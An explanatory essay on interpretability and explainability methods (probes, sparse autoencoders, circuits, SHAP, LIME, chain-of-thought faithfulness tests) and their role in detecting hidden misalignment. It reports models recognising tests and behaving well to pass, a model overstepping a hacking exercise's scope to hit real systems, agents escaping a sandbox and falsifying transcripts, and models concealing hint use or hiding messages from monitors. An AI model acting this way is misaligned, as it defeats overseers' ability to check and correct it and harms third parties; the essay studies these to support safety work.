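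More tests don't help if a system can recognise them and behaves differently during them. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Repeating the same test would have kept producing good results. A sufficiently capable AI system might learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone programming it to. Testing it in ordinary use, as London recommends, would help unless the system could also tell when people were watching. This possibility is one reason to look inside the most advanced models.

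## The view that advanced AI must be understood from the inside

A system that recognises tests is more worrying if it can also act on its own. The bank's network only produces a score, so nobody needs to ask what it is trying to achieve. Many language models, however, now work as *agents*, meaning they run programs, browse the internet and take many steps towards a goal that someone has set. A person overseeing an agent may understand every step and still not know what result the steps will produce together. Researchers say that a model has an *aim* if it tends to choose actions that bring about a particular result in many situations, and finds another way to reach it when one is blocked. They call a model *misaligned* if its aims or behaviour conflict with what its developers intended.

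In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

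A feature attribution might show which words in the instructions led to one of the model's commands. But the institute also needs to know whether the model mistook real computers for part of the exercise or carried on despite evidence that they were real. A better-sealed test might be enough if the model was mistaken, but if it carried on despite the evidence, Anthropic has to change the model.

### Why good behaviour can't settle the question

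*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for looking inside advanced AI models. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but the developers of a language model only set the conditions under which it learns, so they can't predict everything it will do. Training might produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and conversation would not reliably reveal it. Amodei compares relying on conversation to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

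The same opacity makes it hard to prove that the danger is real. When Amodei wrote, experiments had shown models deceiving people under somewhat artificial conditions, but nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in ordinary use. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable. He thought evidence from inside a model was most likely to settle the matter.

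A small calculation shows why passing a test may prove little. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden harmful aim (all the numbers are invented). Models without such an aim always pass the safety tests, and models with one pass with probability *q*. After a pass, the chance of a hidden aim is

0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9).

If the tests catch nine out of ten models with hidden aims, *q* is 0.1 and the chance falls to about 1%. If such models recognise every test and behave well, *q* is 1 and the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the developer runs.

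Behaviour is still useful evidence, because a deceptive model has to recognise every test and a single mistake could expose it. But a developer can't work out *q* from the results, because a model that fools every test gets the same results as a sound one.

Amodei wants developers to be able to give a model something like a brain scan that would very likely find a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and gaps in its defences against misuse. Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei's own forecast was less ambitious. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He described the situation as a race because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

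The scan would have to stay separate from training. If developers trained a model until its scan looked clean, the model might learn to produce clean scans while keeping the fault. Training that penalises a model's written reasoning raises the same worry. Amodei adds that even using the scan too often to guide training would gradually spoil it as an independent check.

### Probes and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, called the model's *activity*. Many methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this activity, as the AlphaZero researchers did for chess concepts.

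A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for one such direction. To build a probe for deception, researchers could record the activity *h* during many honest and many deceptive answers, and train a logistic regression on it:

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

This is the bank's simple formula, applied to activity instead of facts about an applicant. Suppose *h* has only two numbers, *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −1. Activity of (2, 1) then gives a score of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, or a probability of 88%. Activity of (0.5, 1) gives a score of −1, or 27%.

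Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated *h*. Checking one token takes a few thousand multiplications, whereas a large model needs billions to produce it. Developers can therefore check every conversation. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, says the purpose of this work is to flag hidden misalignment in systems already in use.

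However, a probe can make the same mistake as the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes detect correlations, not causes. If most of the deceptive examples concern money, the probe may detect talk of money rather than deception.

Researchers can check whether a direction affects behaviour by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. A simple way to find a direction is to give the model two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract the activity produced by one from the activity produced by the other.

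Probes only find concepts that somebody has thought of. Reading individual units doesn't solve this, because most units in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two units can hold three concepts:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

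The first unit responds to all three, so its value alone means little. But activity of (−0.5, 0.87) matches B exactly.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns such directions without being told what they mean. Its first half converts the activity *h* into strengths for a long list of *features*, most of which are zero. Its second half multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to get *h**, a reconstruction of the activity. Training minimises

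‖*h* − *h**‖² + λ × sum of the strengths.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once.

A simple autoencoder might multiply the activity by each direction and replace negative results with zero. For (−0.5, 0.87), this correctly gives strengths of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If A and B are both at full strength, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the calculated strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The autoencoder identifies the right concepts, but its reconstruction is half as strong as the real activity.

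Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One represented hesitation, and another kinds of music that express discontent. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's models, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most about 3% of them.

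### Circuits and readouts in words

A list of features doesn't show how a model uses them. Researchers therefore trace *circuits*, groups of features that activate each other in steps. In Amodei's example, someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

Researchers can test such a circuit by suppressing "Texas" and activating "California", which should make the model answer "Sacramento". But a negative result can be hard to interpret. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may take over its work, so the disabled part can look less important than it is. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, lists this *self-repair* among the obstacles to fully understanding a network.

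By April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, though Amodei expected a single model to contain millions. The Dallas circuit explains a one-word answer, but an agent may write thousands of words and use many tools before it does anything harmful. Google DeepMind's team finds that most existing techniques work poorly on this sort of behaviour.

More recent tools translate a model's internal activity into words. One of them, Anthropic's *Jacobian lens*, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of rates, which here describe how much each number later in the network would change if a number at the middle layer rose slightly. These rates vary with the text, so the lens averages them over many positions to get one fixed table for each layer. The table converts activity into a list of likely words. For the Dallas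 question, a good readout from a middle layer would include "Texas", although the model never writes it.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens. Some positions produce very noisy rates that corrupt the average, so the new version sorts the activity into clusters, calculates a table for each and combines the tables with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

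Other tools use a second language model to describe the activity in sentences, which can express things that a list of words can't, such as a suspicion that the user is running a test. But the second model can make things up. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post critical of this work, warns that it can hallucinate the reasoning that an overseer wants to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given description. A related weakness is that the tools Karvonen and colleagues tested almost never stated what had caused a behaviour.

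### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

One of the simplest methods has already changed the result of a real safety check. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing misalignment tests on the model, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

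Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction for a model's awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activity. The model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, though the field had spent far more effort on them.

The audit is good evidence that a score of 0% was misleading, but 8% isn't necessarily the true rate. Steering removed only part of the model's awareness, so the rate without any awareness might be higher. Subtracting a direction can also disturb a model in other ways, so some of the misbehaviour might be a side effect. Google DeepMind's team considers ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Researchers can check for them by subtracting random directions of the same size and seeing whether the model misbehaves just as often.

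### Full understanding, useful results and curiosity

Nanda and colleagues concluded from the audit that researchers can do useful safety work with a very incomplete understanding of a model. Their team at Google DeepMind had once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but gave up that goal partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity with few features. The reconstructions improved, but nobody could say how accurate they had to be, or what researchers could do with more accurate ones.

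The team learned more by giving the autoencoders practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. But they were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows any facts about a person or thing.

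Google DeepMind's team now recommends choosing a *proxy task*, which has a measurable result and stands in for a goal that researchers can't yet study directly. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and another can try to discover it. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only when those fail. It admits that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only notices explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on the proxy task but miss a model that lies more carefully.

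Testing tools on a list of known problems is a weakness if the goal is Amodei's scan, which should also find problems that nobody has named. A tool that finds the known ones may still miss the others. But the team objects to full reverse-engineering because it still looks far out of reach, not because it would be useless. The team calls such work one bet among several and wants to judge it by results too.

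Some readers thought that this way of choosing projects would exclude the most important discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Both may be right, since small steps can be the best way to make today's models safer even if they never lead to a theory of how models think.

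*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the pragmatic programme by arguing that the more important purpose of interpretability is to expand human knowledge, as in the work that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters. Bau accepts that interpretability can also help catch models whose output differs from what they represent internally, but he considers this less important. He also defends a purely scientific purpose, because AI gives people a second example of intelligence, which they can take apart.

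Bau takes Galileo as his model. In 1609 Galileo showed Venice's senators that his telescope could reveal ships hours before the naked eye could see them, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, because Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the passage.

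With that correction, the two positions are closer than they look. Google DeepMind's team also allows curiosity-driven projects, though it suggests limiting the first exploration to about two weeks and then testing the findings. Any prediction that might prove false can serve as the test. Galileo's claim about Jupiter would have passed, because other astronomers could look for the moons themselves. The two sides still disagree mainly about which questions deserve the effort. The team wants work that produces useful results within about ten years and helps AI development go well, whereas Bau would study what thinking is even without a practical reason.

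### Monitoring what a model doesn't write

Anthropic has long pursued a full understanding of AI models, and has now also moved towards nearer-term goals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the company's interpretability team was concentrating on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating the model's activity into text was proving tractable.

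Another reason for the change is what models can now do. Developers can monitor an agent by reading its output and its chain of thought, but this works less well if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning that a model does write down may also misrepresent how it reached its answer.

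Investigators have also had to explain real incidents. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts that the agents had written and had looked for ways to falsify. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any examination of the model's internal activity.

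Henry takes this as a reason to develop ways of reading models from the inside. The incident only partly supports that conclusion. OpenAI says its ordinary monitoring of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running, and an internal monitor would also have had to be running to help. The investigation afterwards provides a stronger argument for internal evidence, because METR had to reconstruct events from records that the agents had tried to alter.

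Anthropic already bases monitors in its production systems on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly says of monitoring in general that many techniques are new and that how well they work is poorly understood. With 2027 a few weeks away, the tools still fall some way short of Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most problems.

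Unreliable tools can still be useful for finding problems, though much less so for ruling them out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a tool detects half of such aims and raises a false alarm for 1% of models without one. An alarm raises the chance of a hidden aim to about 85%, while finding nothing lowers it only to about 5%.

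In practice, developers don't know what share of hidden aims the tool detects. They can measure its success on aims they have planted, but aims that arise on their own may look different. The tool may also miss aims that affect a model's activity only in situations the developers never try, just as a heat map can't highlight a hospital's tag on an X-ray that doesn't have one.

### What confidence in low risk rests on

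Developers nonetheless have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Among other things, it claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Looking inside a model is most directly relevant to the claim about hidden misalignment. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

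*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined this argument for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

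The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Since they had no independent access to the models, their review is better evidence about the strength of Anthropic's argument than about the models.

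A model's limited capability is a reasonable basis for confidence that it is safe, but that basis weakens as models improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful aim, a 1% chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If these chances are independent, the overall risk of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.02%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1%. To bring the risk back to 0.02% with the same safeguards, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a harmful aim from 10% to 0.2%.

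A scan that found nothing could justify such a reduction only if the scanning method detected about 98% of harmful aims, and present tools are far from that. In the AuditBench experiments with planted behaviours, they helped the investigator only slightly on some models and hardly at all on others. For now, interpretability can expose a false assurance, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it can't replace limited capability as the main reason for believing a model is safe.

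## Do explanations describe what the model does?

An explanation that misdescribes a model can still persuade people, but it has little other use. An applicant who acts on it may spend years changing the wrong thing, and a developer may try to fix a fault the model doesn't have. Rudin argued that a simple post-hoc explanation of a complicated model must be partly wrong or incomplete. Whether that matters depends on how the common methods work and what people conclude from them.

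### Fitting a formula around one case

Suppose a bank's fraud detector checks two facts about each payment: whether it goes to a new recipient (A) and whether somebody made it at night (B). It gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Payment | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 |
| A only | 10 |
| B only | 0 |
| Both | 30 |

The detector has flagged a night-time payment to a new recipient, and an employee wants to know how much each fact contributed to the score of 30.

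LIME, the method that revealed the snow behind the wolf classifier's answers, makes altered copies of the case with some features switched off. It runs the model on these copies and looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises

sum over copies *z* of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the model's output for a copy and *g*(*z*) is the formula's. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the real case, and Ω(*g*) penalises complicated formulas. *Why Should I Trust You?* uses the weight exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the real case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. It also limits the number of features in the formula. For photographs, a feature is a patch of similar pixels, and switching it off means greying it out.

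For the flagged payment, suppose LIME tries each of the four combinations once, and each feature it switches off cuts that copy's weight to a third. A adds 30 to the score when B is present and 10 when B is absent. The comparison with B present counts three times as much because it is closer to the real payment, so LIME gives A a value of (3 × 30 + 10) / 4 = 25. B adds 20 when A is present and 0 when A is absent, so it gets (3 × 20 + 0) / 4 = 15. If σ were changed so that all copies had equal weight, A would get 20 and B would get 10, even though the model is the same.

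### Sharing out a prediction

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned them into SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. The value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = sum over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

*S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in that set, and *n* is the total number of features. The formula averages what feature *i* contributes over every possible order of adding the features.

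In the fraud detector, A and B can come in only two orders. If A comes first, it adds 10 and B then adds 20. If B comes first, it adds 0 and A then adds 30. A therefore receives (10 + 30) / 2 = 20, and B receives (20 + 0) / 2 = 10.

These values add up to the score of 30, whereas the LIME formula with values of 25 and 15 estimates the score at only 28.75. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values have three properties: they match the model's output exactly, they give nothing to absent features, and a feature's value never falls if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much in every combination. They also found weights that make LIME's calculation produce Shapley values.

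Calculating SHAP values exactly is slow because 20 features form more than a million combinations, so programs usually use a sample of them. A harder problem is that most models can't run with an input missing. To leave out an applicant's debt ratio, SHAP averages the model's output over debt ratios the applicant might have had. The usual shortcut is to take these ratios from other applicants, as if the debt ratio were unrelated to the other inputs.

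The result then depends on who the other applicants are. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. In the bank's simple loan formula, four-year-old accounts added 0.4 to the refused applicant's score. If the average applicant's accounts are ten years old, SHAP gives 0.1 × (4 − 10) = −0.6, so the same fact now counts against the applicant. Both numbers are correct, because the first compares the applicant with somebody who has brand-new accounts and the second with the average applicant.

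### What 20 and 10 leave out

In this detector, paying at night adds 20 to the score if the recipient is new and nothing otherwise. An employee who sees that B received 10 might wrongly conclude that paying at night raises the score by 10.

Very different models can also have the same Shapley values. In all three of these, A receives 20 and B receives 10:

| Features present | Fraud detector | Separate effects | Overlapping effects |
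|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B only | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the customer had made the payment during the day, the score would have fallen by 20 in the first model, by 10 in the second and not at all in the third. The employee can't tell from the Shapley values which of these is true, or whether 30 is a sensible score for this payment.

Even a faithful attribution can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world rather than the model. Suppose one microphone records a voice and traffic noise, and another records only the traffic. A model can best recover the voice by subtracting the second recording from the first. An attribution that gives the second recording a large share describes this model correctly, but that recording contains none of the voice.

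### Scrambling the network

A simple way to detect an unfaithful method is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with methods that produce heat maps of images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels. The network matched these labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

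Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same heat maps before and after the researchers randomised the model's weights. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model. GradCAM and plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, passed both tests.

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, was harder to judge. Its heat maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, stopped correlating with the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives partly because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the blank image. In an image of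 a white digit on black, the background matches the blank image, so it gets zero whatever the network has learned. A person checking these maps by eye could easily think a useless network was sound.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of the weight test depends on the images. Its networks learned to recognise one object in pictures that contained more than one, such as a digit and a shape. The heat maps then highlighted the object that determined the answer and looked different from those of a random network, so even Guided Backpropagation passed. Pictures of a single object probably give a different result because a heat map has little else to highlight, whether or not it reflects the network.

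The objection weakens the case for rejecting particular methods outright, but it doesn't make their maps informative on the images where they failed. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a method is faithful, because a heat map can depend on the model's weights and still misrepresent what those weights do.

### Models built to deceive

A company can also design a model so that explanations of it are misleading. LIME and the usual versions of SHAP run the model on artificial cases, such as an applicant with one person's income and another person's age. Many of these cases don't resemble any real applicant, so a dishonest lender could add a program that detects them, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. The lender's model would use race to decide about real applicants and apply a harmless rule to the artificial ones, so the explanation would show mainly the harmless rule.

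Researchers have used several real datasets, including the COMPAS data, to build classifiers that were racist by design, but LIME and SHAP produced innocent-looking explanations for them. An auditor could still have exposed the bias by comparing the classifiers' decisions about real people.

Artificial inputs can cause problems even when no one is being dishonest. Freiesleben and König point out that models trained on the same data, with similar accuracy, can disagree about inputs unlike any they were trained on. Testing a model on such inputs helps check how robust it is, but is less informative about how it treats the inputs it is meant to handle.

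### When methods disagree

People who use several explanation methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into this. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. One of their measures is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top *k*. Stricter ones also require the same rank or the same sign. The results varied greatly with the data:

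- On COMPAS data with a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave some defendants negatively correlated rankings, so what one method ranked high the other tended to rank low.
- On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.
- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

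The researchers also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is false. Freiesleben and König call it a misconception that XAI methods can be wrong, because each describes one aspect of the model and leaves out others. Biecek and Samek also deny that there is a single true explanation for methods to approximate. The fraud detector example supports this view, where A's share was 25 by one calculation and 20 by another, and neither contained a mistake. Methods also disagreed about logistic regressions, whose formulas anyone can read.

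This defence shows that the calculation is correct, but people can still draw false conclusions from the result. A Shapley value of 10 for B is correct, but the conclusion "paying by day would have lowered the score by 10" is false. LIME's formula is meant to approximate the model near one case, and it can fail to do even that. *Why Should I Trust You?* says that if a model is highly nonlinear even near that case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and suggests showing users an estimate of how well the formula fits. So it makes more sense to ask whether a particular conclusion from an explanation is true than whether the method is faithful in general.

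Agreement isn't proof either. LIME and SHAP both test photographs by removing patches, so they may share whatever errors this introduces.

### What attributions can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some conclusions commonly drawn from feature attributions can be no better than guesses. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is *linear* if, when a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

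A case with one input shows why it holds. Suppose a third of applicants have a debt ratio of 0.4, a third 0.5 and a third 0.6, and two models give them these scores:

| Debt ratio | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

An applicant with a ratio of 0.5 scores 4 in both models. Since the average is 5, completeness requires an attribution of −1 in both. Reducing the ratio to 0.4 would raise the score to 9 in Model 1 but lower it to 1 in Model 2. Someone who sees only the −1 has to give the same advice about changing the ratio in both cases, and it will be wrong for one of the models.

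The problem remains when a model has more inputs. If the model adds up a separate curve for each input, SHAP bases each input's attribution on that input's curve. We can then bend the debt curve near the applicant's level of debt and compensate elsewhere without changing any attribution. A neural network is flexible enough to learn either the original curve or the bent one.

The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often. A bank could design its model so that more debt never raises the score. That would rule out Model 2, and the applicant could reduce the debt without lowering the score. For a model without this guarantee, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends running the model repeatedly on the changes that matter. In the example, a single run with a ratio of 0.4 answers the question.

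*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, for inputs that carry much the same information. Income and debt ratio, for example, are often strongly correlated, so one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on debt ratio. A ranking of inputs by importance must then change between the two models, unless it is wrong about one of them or declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues checked the result with the proof assistant Lean. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and when two inputs are interchangeable, each is equally likely to rank higher.

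They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1%. This suits a researcher who wants to know which inputs help predict default, but it suits an applicant less, because only one model refused the loan. If that model relied on income, an average that shows a tie between income and another input misdescribes the decision. American lenders would have particular trouble using such an average, since they must state the factors they actually scored.

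### Hints that models don't mention

Faithfulness is also in doubt when a language model writes out its reasoning, because the text may leave out what determined the answer. Anthropic compares its test of this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student admits to using it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer.
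3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer.
4. Check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both are reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a rate of 59% for R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training.

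*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on model size and more on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints attributed to a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

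These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them, as the results for R1 show:

| Experiment | R1 acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% |
| Young, judged by keywords and then three other AI models | 94.8% |

Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the model may have changed. But the last two rows cover the same answers, judged in two ways. The keyword search counts any mention of the hint, even if the model wrote "the professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then chose C. Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

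The test can also make models look worse than they are. Young assumes the hint caused every switch to the hinted answer, but an unsure model may switch anyway. Suppose a model switches 200 times and acknowledges the hint in 120 of them, or 60%. If 30 of the other 80 switches would have happened without the hint, the true rate is 120 out of 170, or 71%. Researchers can estimate how many switches would have happened anyway by counting how often the model switches to wrong answers that nobody suggested.

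Models often mention a hint in their reasoning but not in the answer they give the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared only in the reasoning, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither place. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was an extreme case, mentioning the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but never in its final answer. A user who reads only the answer may therefore get a much less faithful explanation than one who reads all the reasoning.

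### When a task needs written steps

Defenders of monitoring reply that an overseer doesn't need a perfect account of the model's computation. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can be informative for monitoring if it correlates with behaviour that matters for safety, even when it is not strictly faithful.

The reply is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing. Copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning, so the model can do it without mentioning the hint. An agent trying to break into a computer network may have to keep track of what it has tried and plan its next steps. If it can't do all this internally, it has to write some of it down, where a monitor can read it.

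Young also describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Its explanations were often unfaithful, but they might still be good enough for a monitor that looks for bad influences. Less encouragingly, models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This doesn't refute the defence, since exploiting a hint needs no written steps, but it shows how narrow the defence is. Models can also hide information in text that looks innocent to people. And as models get better at solving problems without written steps, fewer tasks need them.

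### Testing explanations by intervention

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by changing them. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68". A researcher replaces 68 with 58 and lets the model continue. If it answers 398, it used the written step. If it answers 408, it either did not use the step or corrected the mistake, and cutting the reasoning off before that step can help to show which. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, altered the reasoning of Claude models in these ways and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

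A model can use every written step and still be influenced by something it leaves out, so researchers need a second test alongside this one. They could keep the chain of thought the same, delete the hint from the question and ask for the answer again. If the answer changes, the hint was affecting it in a way that the written reasoning doesn't capture.

Interventions on a model's inputs can test attributions in the same way, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the copyright tag onto a picture of a car. But removing an input may create an unrealistic case. Krishna and colleagues describe an alternative that retrains the model without the inputs an explanation ranks highest. This avoids unrealistic cases but tests a new model instead of the one that made the decision. Researchers can also build a model with a known rule and check whether the explanation method recovers it, but a method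 that passes may still fail on models that learned their own rules.

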